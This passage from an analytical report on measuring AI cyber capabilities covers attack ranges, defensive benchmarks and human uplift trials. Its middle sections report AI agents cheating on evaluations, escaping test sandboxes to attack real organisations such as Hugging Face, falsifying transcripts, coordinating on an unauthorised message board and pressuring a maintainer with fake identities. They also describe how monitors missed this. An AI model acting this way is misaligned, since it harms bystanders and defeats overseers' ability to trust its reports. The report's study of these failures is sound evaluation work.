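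More ranges would therefore be more useful than more runs. AISI says it has built "a series of harder ranges" since April 2026, but public accounts of the test name only Zero Energy, and no post listed on AISI's blog up to 26 October is about a new range. Models that solve the hardest range may well solve the easier ones too, but a range that looks easier to its designers is not necessarily easier for an agent, as the difficulty labels on Irregular's tasks have shown.

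AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network in the next version of Zero Energy, and to run it from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Comparing the two would show how much of the difficulty comes from getting in. The comparison will be clearest if AISI also retests the Astra models from the inside, since otherwise a lower success rate could be due to the stronger isolation.

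### Adding active defenders

Zero Energy's endpoint protection was a step towards a defended network, but AISI had planned to go further. In April it wrote that ranges without defences would soon fail to distinguish between the most capable models, and it announced work on ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. In early 2025, Ghanem had already described defensive tools as part of the institute's range design. But in July 2026 AISI said its ranges still lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts, and Zero Energy had no defence team in December. RAND has also called for tests with active defenders, not only passive, vulnerable systems.

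Tests with human attackers suggest how much a defence team can affect the outcome of an attack. In August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the results of simulated intrusions by its own specialists at two critical-infrastructure organisations. According to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), one organisation's security team stopped the intrusion within minutes, while the other's received alerts but largely let the attack continue.

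A median run of 15.4 hours would have given a team like the first plenty of time to act if the agent had set off an alert early. The result against a team like the second might have been much the same as with no defenders. A score from a range with a defence team therefore depends on the defenders as well as the agent, and it means little unless testers also report how good the defenders were.

Ranges with active defenders are difficult to use for tracking trends. Human defenders get tired. They also learn from one run to the next, so a later model would face a better team than an earlier one. Human defenders are also expensive, since twelve runs of about 15 hours would require roughly 185 hours of watching for a single model. AI defenders would be cheaper and testers could keep them unchanged, but a fixed defender would soon be out of date, and replacing it would make later results hard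 to compare with earlier ones.

Even in a test without defenders, testers could get some evidence of whether defenders would have stopped the agent by recording when each run first sets off an alert and when it reaches the goal. Suppose an agent triggers an alert after two hours and succeeds after 15. Only a team that shut it out within 13 hours of the alert would have stopped it. Testers could then report the success rate for several response times, from a few minutes to a day, using the same times for every model.

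The method would be imprecise, because an agent told that alerts have consequences might work more quietly, and one that loses access might find another way in. Testers would at least have to tell the agent that alerts count against it. Agents had no reason to be quiet on AISI's earlier ranges, so the noise they made there is weak evidence of how easily defenders would detect them in a real attack.

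## When agents cheat or leave the test environment

A cyber score is valid only if the agent solved the task with the skill under test and stayed inside the test environment. Agents sometimes get the answer without doing the task, for instance by finding the flag in a solution posted online. If testers miss this, they credit the model with a skill it may not have. Agents also sometimes act on systems outside the test, such as a real company's website. This can harm bystanders. It also makes the score unreliable, because testers no longer know what the agent was attacking or what help it had.

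### Why cyber agents are prone to both

A cyber agent's job is to get into systems meant to keep it out. The skills that let it read a protected file on the target may also let it read the scoring program's files or reach a machine unrelated to the test. Testers have usually switched off the safeguards that would interrupt the agent.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that cyber tests favour persistence and creative ways round obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. The number of runs matters because the behaviour can be very rare. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 of the company's advanced simulations. If the rate were one in 10,000, the chance of at least one incident would be about 10% in 1,000 runs and 63% in 10,000.

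Broken tasks increase the risk that an agent will cheat or leave the test environment. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model kept looking for another way to succeed and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Training may also contribute, because developers train models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a flawed task can reward a shortcut. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not go as far. This is fairly direct evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour. However,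 another language model simulated the result of every action, and Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training is the only cause.

### Attempts to cheat, and how testers spot them

AISI counts an action as cheating if it breaks the task's rules or goes outside the task's scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions, attacking a system other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

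These figures count attempts, and they are probably too low because AISI's automated monitor can miss some. AISI's staff also read transcripts, the records of what the agents did, for all its published capability evaluations. As far as AISI knows, no model got a published result by cheating, so the figures do not mean that published scores are inflated by the same amount.

AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how often it cheats. The differences between the three OpenAI models are small enough to be due to chance. However, CAISI cites an experiment with deliberately impossible versions of common benchmarks, in which more capable models generally cheated more. Both findings could be right, because cheating is the only way to score on an impossible task, and a stronger model may be better at finding a way to cheat.

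The two institutes' results are also hard to compare because CAISI's definition of cheating includes behavior that breaks no explicit rule. When CAISI searched Cybench runs for answers taken from the internet, it found three cases for GPT-5, one for OpenAI's o3 and none for any other model. Three such answers would add 7.5 percentage points to a score based on one attempt at each of the 40 tasks, and less to a score based on more attempts.

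Testers can notice cheating from unexpected network traffic or from an answer that comes too quickly. If a task needs ten steps and the agent submits the flag after three commands, it has probably found the flag some other way. Reading the transcript can confirm whether the agent cheated, but a large testing program produces too many transcripts for people to read. CAISI therefore uses AI reviewers and gives them a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples of what counts as cheating.

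Cyber transcripts are especially hard to screen because legitimate work looks like an attack. Irregular found that existing monitoring tools flag most of what an agent is supposed to do. Asking the model does not solve the problem either, because in AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

### One model, three time horizons

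Even when testers detect cheating, they have to decide how to score it. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, solves four properly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the testers drop those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had run with the same type of scaffold. The model's estimated 50% time horizon depended mostly on the scoring rule.

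| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

An increase from 11.3 to 71 hours is about 2.7 doublings, and an increase from 11.3 to 270 hours is about 4.6. If software horizons double every 4.2 months, as AISI calculated from METR's earlier results, the choice of rule changes apparent progress by 11 to 19 months.

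METR normally counts cheating as failure. That avoids crediting a model with work it did not do, but it underestimates a model that took a shortcut on a task it could have solved properly. Counting cheating as success overestimates a model that could not have solved the task properly. Dropping the runs left METR with no data for several long tasks, which matter most for a strong model's horizon. It also assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if the model tends to cheat when it is stuck.

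METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgment may be reasonable for one model, but it is not useful for tracking progress, because an estimate based on the trend cannot show whether the trend has changed.

The usual rule of counting every case of cheating as a failure could also distort a trend. If each new model cheated more than the last, progress would look slower than it was. The best remedy is to close the loophole, state the rules clearly and repeat all the attempts at the affected tasks. Repeating only the attempts that involved cheating would introduce the same bias as in Lyptus's reruns.

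### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of real software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but some got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

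Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it could remove non-public information from the report.

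The attack grew out of an attempt to cheat. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. This fits the agents' messages, and many agents had already concluded that their tasks had no proper solution.

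The investigators also found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record. The changes were small, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. Even so, testers can't rely on transcripts alone if the agent can alter them.

The runs were also no longer independent, because the agents shared their findings on the message board. Confidence intervals like those for AISI's ranges treat each run as a separate attempt, but these runs were closer to one very large attempt. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even over a long run. A score from these runs would therefore be a poor measure of one agent, although the attack revealed an ability that ExploitGym was not designed to test.

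### Real targets in Irregular's and AISI's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 runs. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the tests. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

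On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also broken into a real website during one of Irregular's tests. Irregular says that the same scenario affected several customers and that the later disclosures concern the same underlying problem, so there were fewer separate faults than announcements. It also argues that the case reveals little about the models' capabilities, because the website lacked common protections.

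Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, but later withdrew part of this explanation because it had relied too much on the models' written reasoning. That reasoning often described the real internet as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real. When researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in its original run and made it clearer that the targets were real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

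An unreleased research model stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real, and in July Anthropic cited this as grounds for cautious optimism. In most later reruns, the model continued the attack. A single run is weak evidence of both how a model tends to behave and what it can do.

The first search had also missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe. Some of its newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify everything in it as simulated. Its live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably in tests.

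AISI's incident in late July was different because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in the 10 affected runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

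The nine Mythos 5 runs are not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. A faulty prompt also led agents in some runs to conclude that the task had no solution within its intended scope. The prompt explains only part of the misbehavior, since agents also misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed.

### Realism and containment

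Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It resumed internal tests after a short break, but outside tests of unreleased models stopped for "several weeks", Reuters reported on 31 August. Anthropic said that day that the outside tests had restarted.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to seal the environment from the internet by default, check that every task is solvable, and monitor runs as they happen. Testers must also specify in the prompt which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet." That instruction still applies if a tester leaves the environment connected by mistake, whereas "you do not have internet access" would then be false and may encourage a model to treat real systems as simulated.

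AISI also decided that testers must justify internet access each time, and began adding live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. Mathur reported that by December AISI had run Zero Energy with the internet off. That range's misconfigured router therefore affected only the result and put no outside organisation at risk.

Containment makes tests less realistic. Irregular points out that real attackers use the internet, and AISI had allowed agents internet access partly so they could download tools. An offline score may therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with the same model. Instructions that forbid deceiving people have a similar effect, because a criminal would not give them.

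Offline tests, however, make it easier to compare models. Testers can give every model the same stored copy of tools and documentation, whereas the internet changes between tests and someone may post a solution. Each agent would need its own copy, so that agents could not use it to communicate. As with any change of set-up, testers would also have to run older models offline. If live monitors end some runs early, testers need to report how many and how they scored them, because a run stopped by a false alarm can look like a failure by the model.

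Anthropic has also begun testing before release for the behaviour that its earlier checks missed. In a simulated task with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. In every harmful run, the newer models first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the rate on real systems could be quite different.

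## Measuring defensive capability

Defenders have to find flaws before attackers do, fix them, detect intrusions, shut intruders out, and repair the damage. Tests of finding flaws are much like tests of attack, since both require an agent to locate a flaw and prove it is real, but the other jobs are harder to score.

Patches are harder to test than attacks. An attack only has to work once, and a program can confirm that it did by checking for a flag, but no set of tests can fully confirm that a patch blocks every way of using the flaw or that it leaves the rest of the program working. When testing intrusion detectors, testers have to count false alarms as well as missed attacks, because a detector that raises an alarm at every event would miss no attacks but be useless. If an agent can also respond to alarms, a false alarm may do damage, for example by leading the agent to disconnect a server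 that a hospital needs.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year competition for systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source programs written in C and Java. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scored tasks contained 63 planted flaws. The organisers wrote most of them for the competition so that no model could have seen them in training.

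A proof was an input that triggers the flaw. A patch earned 3 to 6 points and a proof earned 1 or 2, because a patch saves developers more work. The organisers tested each patch against the proofs from all the teams, so a patch that blocked only one way of triggering the flaw could fail. Wrong submissions reduced a team's score, but only slightly at first. A team that was right half the time on a task lost 6% of its points for it.

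In the final, the systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37% and patched 25%. Part of the rise in patching may reflect a rule change, because a patch in the semifinal counted only if the same team had also proved the flaw existed.

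The scores reflect reliability more than skill. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than the runner-up, but two of its main rivals stopped scoring partway through, possibly because one very large program filled their disks. Zhang, Park and colleagues later ran simpler methods on the same 63 flaws. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs, found 34 of them without a language model. Six of the seven systems each found 7 to 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed, which is better evidence than the scores of what language models added.

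DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the average cost at about $152 per task, where a task is one successful proof, patch, assessment of a bug report, or bundle linking these together. It also reports total spending of $359,000, enough for about 2,360 successes at that price. If all seven teams had proved, patched and bundled every planted flaw and assessed all 13 bug reports, they would have had only about 1,400 successes. The average therefore seems to include repeated proofs of the same flaw, and one team submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Dividing total spending by the 43 patched flaws gives about $8,300 per flaw, although that includes the cost of seven teams doing the same work.

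### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

Zhang, Park and colleagues also gave two coding agents a working proof of concept for each of the 63 flaws and asked for a patch. An automatic check tested whether the patched program compiled, blocked the proof of concept and passed its functional tests. Two experts then reviewed the patches that passed.

| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed the automatic checks | Flaws with a patch that experts judged correct |
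|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) | 53 (84%) | 33 (52%) |
| MultiRetrieval (a minimal patching agent) | 57 (90%) | 31 (49%) |

The automatic checks made both agents look far better than they were and ranked them in the wrong order. Some patches limited how many times a loop could run instead of fixing the error that made it endless. A patch to an image library stopped a crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. The two highest-scoring teams in the final did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong.

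Both agents used models from 2025, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. Automatic checks alone could not confirm this, and the expert review took a person-week for each agent.

### Attacking and fixing the same flaw

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sets agents offensive and defensive tasks on the same 40 flaws in 25 real systems. Organisations had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485 for reporting each flaw. One flaw, for example, let a user delete another organisation's project, and adding one condition to a database command fixed it.

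Each flaw has three tasks. In Detect, the agent gets no hint and has to find a flaw and write an exploit for it. The exploit counts if it works on the current program but fails once the testers patch one of the known flaws, or if it causes certain kinds of damage, such as making the server unavailable. In Exploit, the agent gets a description of the flaw and has to write an exploit for it. In Patch, it gets the description and has to change the code so that the testers' own exploit fails while the program's other checks still pass.

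The table compares two models, each with a commercial coding scaffold and with a simpler one that the researchers built. Agents had up to three attempts at each task.

| Model and scaffold | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, OpenAI's Codex CLI | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| o3, researchers' scaffold | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Code | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, researchers' scaffold | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |

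Both models were much better at patching than at exploiting with the commercial scaffolds, but slightly better at exploiting with the researchers' scaffold. Zhang, Ji and colleagues suggest that the commercial tools for reading and editing files help with patches but not with exploits. Whether a model appears to favour defence can therefore depend on its scaffold.

The Patch scores may also be too high, because the testers normally check a patch against only one exploit. If 38% of the patches that passed were wrong, as with Claude Code in the AI Cyber Challenge study, a score of 90% would fall to 56%. That study used different flaws, so this shows only how large the error could be. The models date from early 2025, so their scores don't measure current ability.

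### Detecting intrusions

Amazon Web Services tested its own investigation agent on 794 cases based on 129 patterns from real incidents. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent recognised 97.1% of the real attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms.

How useful such an agent is depends on how rare attacks are. If a share $r$ of all alerts is real, the share of accepted alerts that is real is

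$$\frac{0.971\,r}{0.971\,r+0.266\,(1-r)}.$$

If one alert in ten is real, 29% of the alerts the agent passes on are real. If one in a hundred is real, that share falls to 3.6%. Out of 1,000 alerts, the agent would pass on about 10 real attacks and 263 false alarms. In that case, it would have to dismiss about 99% of false alarms, up from 73%, for half of the alerts it passes on to be real. The calculation assumes that everyday false alarms are as hard to recognise as the ones in the benchmark, and many may be easier.

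BOTS v1 is a public exercise in which agents search a company's logs and answer questions about two known attacks. It avoids this problem by leaving out false alarms. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, but it also earned 50% when given the questions without the logs, so it may have seen the answers in training. Claude Fable 5 scored 88.4% with the logs and 14.6% without them, which is better evidence of real investigation.

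### Responding to an intrusion

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do after a successful attack. The researchers broke into ten cloud machines and gave each agent a copy of a machine's disk, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. The agent had to work out what had happened and write a plan to repair the machine. Three language models then graded its reports against 280 checkpoints written by security experts.

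The best of 23 models, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 72.4% across detection and planning. Every model scored higher on detecting problems than on planning repairs, and GPT-5.5's gap was 34.7 percentage points. On average, the models earned only 58.8% of the detection points for persistence mechanisms, the changes an intruder makes to keep access. No model found everything and planned a complete repair on any of the ten machines. This failure matters more than the average score because a single remaining back door may let the intruder return. The agents only wrote plans, so the test does not show whether their repairs would have worked.

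*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) let agents act while a simulated attack was still in progress. They could disconnect a machine, block a web domain or reset a user's account. It tested four models on 40 episodes each.

| Model | Episodes in which it acted | Episodes with at least one wrong action | Share of the episodes with action that included a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
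| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

Barnes describes Sonnet 4.5 as partly calibrated because it waited longer and made fewer mistakes. The last column, calculated from the other two, suggests that it made fewer mistakes mainly because it acted less often. When it did act, it was about as likely as DeepSeek 3.2 or Gemini 3 to hit a wrong target.

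The benchmark's overall score gives yet another impression. GPT-5.2 scored 3.07 and Sonnet 4.5 only 2.37, because the scoring rule caps the penalty for wrong actions and doesn't penalize failing to stop the attacker. Barnes warns against using this score to decide whether an agent is ready for real work. All four models now have successors.

### Counts of real flaws found

AI systems have also found many flaws that nobody planted. These are some of the best-known counts.

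| Search | Previously unknown flaws | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep agent, by August 2025 | about 20 | Meserole |
| Berkeley team behind CyberGym, 2025 | 15 | Meserole |
| AI Cyber Challenge final, August 2025 | 18, of which 11 patched | DARPA |
| The same final, later count | 25, of which 12 patched | Zhang, Park and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | thousands | Anthropic's announcement |

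Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber give selected defenders access to advanced capabilities. Meserole cites both as examples of AI helping defenders, but he does not say how many flaws they have fixed. OpenAI's Aardvark agent searches code and proposes patches. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported in December 2025 that Aardvark had found new flaws in open-source projects, but it also gave no number.

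These counts do not form a trend because they depend on the size of each search. They also depend on the code being searched, since old, neglected code is likely to contain more flaws than code experts have just examined. Each successful search also leaves fewer easy flaws for the next.

The share of valid reports matters too. A system that submits 1,000 reports, of which 10% are valid, finds 100 flaws but also gives maintainers 900 useless reports to read. One that submits 120 reports, of which 80% are valid, finds 96 flaws and gives them only 24 useless reports. To measure how quickly models improve, testers would have to run successive models on the same code with the same budget, then report the number of distinct, confirmed flaws and the share of reports that were valid.

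The AI Cyber Challenge comes closest, because its budget, running time and programs are all known. Its results also suggest that flaws that weren't planted are harder to fix. The systems patched 80% of the planted flaws they found but, on the later count, only 48% of the others. DARPA's count included 11 patches for these other flaws, all in Java programs, and none for the six flaws in C programs.

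### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Some people see attack and defence as two uses of one skill. Meserole calls the cyber capabilities of advanced models inherently dual-use, because an agent that can find flaws for an attacker can also find them for the system's owner. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that defenders need offensive agents, confined to audited cyber ranges, to predict how attackers will behave. If attack and defence do rely on the same skill, offensive tests also measure defensive capability.

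That seems largely true of finding flaws but less true of the other defensive jobs. In *Beyond Success Rate*, DeepSeek v4 Flash outscored Claude Opus 4.8 on Cybench's attack puzzles, 86% to 76%, but Opus 4.8 outscored it on the log investigation, 94% to 73%. Opus 4.8 refused too few puzzles for refusals to explain its lower score there. Its lead on the investigation may partly reflect memorized answers, so the reversal is only suggestive.

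Others expect attackers to gain first. Zhuo and colleagues point out that an attacker can succeed even if almost every attempt fails. With 10,000 targets and a success rate of 0.1%, an attacker can still expect ten victims. Defenders have to test patches before installing them, and many are slow to install them. Meserole expects small operators in sectors such as water and healthcare to be especially exposed, because automation makes them worth attacking.

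Defenders have the source code, which an attacker may lack, and they can check every change before release. The AI Cyber Challenge suggests that checking changes helps. Of the 22 planted flaws that the systems found and fuzzing missed, 15 were in tasks about a specific change to the code, although such tasks contained only 30 of the 63 flaws. Attackers can also read changes to open-source software, but the developers can still act first. AI companies can also give defenders a new model before releasing it to everyone else.

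These arguments are mostly about speed, so test scores alone cannot settle them. They depend on how long a system stays exposed, from when an attacker has a working exploit until the owner installs the fix. In this invented example, the attacker and the owner both learn of a flaw on day 0.

| | Exploit ready | Fix written | Fix installed | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | day 30 | day 10 | day 70 | 40 |
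| AI speeds up writing exploits and fixes | day 1 | day 0 | day 60 | 59 |
| AI also speeds up installation | day 1 | day 0 | day 7 | 6 |

In the second row, both sides work faster, but the system is exposed for longer because installation still takes 60 days. The finalists' average of 45 minutes per patch covers only the time from finding a flaw to submitting a fix. To determine which side gains, researchers would need dates for each step across many real flaws: discovery, confirmation, fix, release, installation on most systems, and first use in an attack. They would also need to know how often owners had to withdraw a fix because it broke something. None of the tests in this section measures these things.

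### Is defence tracked as regularly as attack?

No series of measurements tracks defensive capability over time as well as the existing ones track attack capability. AISI and Lyptus Research estimate how fast the length of attack tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling, but most defensive results come from a single round of tests. The AI Cyber Challenge had two rounds, but its tasks and rules changed between them, and the competition has ended. AISI's cyber ranges still have no active defenders.

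Existing tests also leave gaps. In March 2026, *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* argued that benchmarks covered only single tasks within incident response, not the whole process. *SecRespond* has since covered much of the investigation and planning. Zhuo and colleagues add that patching benchmarks cover few types of flaw and include few checks that patched software still works in ordinary use.

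One reason for the difference is probably cost, since a program can check a flag for almost nothing while an expert may have to check a patch. Another is that developers' risk policies set thresholds for what a model could do for an attacker, so companies have to run offensive tests before a release but not defensive ones.

Outside groups could start a defensive series more easily than an offensive one, because public models refuse fewer defensive tasks. In *Beyond Success Rate*, GPT-5.6 Sol initially refused 106 of 117 attempts at attack puzzles but none of the 93 attempts at log questions. *SecRespond* would be a reasonable starting point, since it is public and already includes successive models from the same companies. Its maintainers would need to add some private machines to guard against contamination.

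## What test results show about real attackers

A high score shows that an agent can do part of what an attacker has to do. The table lists the main steps from a capable model to real harm and the tests that cover each one.

### From a score to a victim

| Step | Tests that cover it | What those tests mostly leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a capable model to help | Refusal and jailbreak tests, trials with public products | Stolen accounts |
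| Getting into the network | CVE-Bench, FrontierCyber | Phishing and stolen passwords |
| Spreading inside it | AISI's ranges | Cloud services and real users |
| Avoiding detection | Hardly any | Defenders who investigate and respond |
| Making a profit or doing damage | Hardly any | Choosing victims, extortion, moving the money |

Testers switch a model's safeguards off, so capability tests skip an attacker's first step, which is getting past them. Tests of breaking into a network cover only some of the ways attackers get in. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC's annual report found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with an exploit against a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an exploit against a remote service. Phishing and account misuse depend on people and passwords,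 so a model's score on software flaws is a poor guide to how well it could do either.

Collecting the ransom, the last step, can hold attackers back even when the earlier steps go well. The head of the security firm Sygnia said in BolNews' *Canada says hackers using AI tools breached government networks* that when a breached American company tried to pay a ransom in the autumn of 2026, the gang replied that it was too busy and the company would have to wait. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that faster break-ins do not always bring in money correspondingly faster.

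### RAND's trial with 157 people

Tests of agents also leave out the person using the model. A human uplift study compares people who have AI help with similar people who don't. AISI commissioned one from RAND, and *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and others with technical backgrounds, attempted challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. RAND gave a randomly chosen half access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they used as chatbots. Participants had eight hours for the harder challenges.

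The challenges made up three complete attack chains. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant.

The trial was too small to show that AI made no difference. Suppose each group had 40 novices, and 30% of those without AI and 48% of those with it finished the easiest chain. The 95% confidence interval for that 18-point uplift would run from about −3 to +39 percentage points. This result would be compatible with AI giving no help and with AI more than doubling the completion rate.

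The harder chains tell us even less about uplift. If nobody in either group finishes a chain, the measured uplift is zero, even if AI helped people complete most of it. The results do show that the chatbots of 2025 did not enable the participants to complete these attacks.

Aguirre and colleagues also found that novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, which the researchers interpret as AI giving people basic skills or the motivation to continue. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences were not significant either. Comparing only the people who finished can also understate the benefit, because if AI helps slower people finish, their times raise the AI group's average.

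Unlike most capability tests, the trial left the models' safeguards on. Half of the participants with AI got at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts to get an answer. The refusals slowed them down, so the uplift might have been larger with an unrestricted model.

### The same challenges with agents

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026 and, less than a month later, a follow-up that largely superseded it. For the follow-up, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and solving the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and a person intervened only to get round processes that had stopped responding.

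RAND had switched from a chatbot to Claude Code and also used newer models, so the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed. With a chatbot, the user has to run each command and make sense of the errors. Claude Code does both itself, so the user's inexperience matters much less.

RAND concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that technically skilled people with chatbots could not in 2025. This is plausible for the challenges it used, but the follow-up tested agents, not novices, and the challenges came with a target and a goal. A novice criminal would still have to choose a victim and know what to do after getting in.

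The first study became outdated because trials with people are slow. The models dated from August 2025, the sessions lasted until January, and publication took another four months. On AISI's trend, time horizons double every 4.7 months, so they grow almost fourfold in nine months. If the trial were repeated with current agents, everyone with AI might be able to let an agent solve the challenge. The measured uplift would then depend only on how many people failed without AI. Rerunning the challenges with each new agent, as RAND did, is a cheap way to check whether an uplift result is still current.

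### Turning scores into estimates of harm

Neither RAND study estimates how much damage attackers would do. Quantitative risk models attempt this. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine of them, each for a different kind of attack. A model combines four factors:

$$\text{expected annual damage}=N\times a\times(p_1p_2\cdots p_k)\times d$$

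Here $N$ is the number of attackers, $a$ is the number of attacks each attempts in a year, $p_1$ to $p_k$ are the chances of getting through each step once the earlier ones have succeeded, and $d$ is the damage from a successful attack.

The researchers first estimated each factor for attackers with little or no AI, using past cases and threat reports. They then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had a model with a given score on Cybench or BountyBench. In a Delphi study of one scenario, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers also had language models give estimates in the role of experts. One human expert checked the models' estimates for implausible values.

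Each expert gave a best guess and a range for each factor. A Monte Carlo simulation combines the answers by drawing a random value from every range, calculating the damage and repeating this many times. The result is a spread of possible damage instead of a single figure.

The best AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but hope the estimates will help experts see where they disagree.

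One of their scenarios is ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. The numbers below are invented to show how such a model behaves.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attacks per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of getting in | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of spreading undetected | 25% | 30% |
| Chance of encrypting files and causing the damage | 40% | 50% |
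| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1 million |
| **Expected annual damage** | **$20 million** | **$81 million** |

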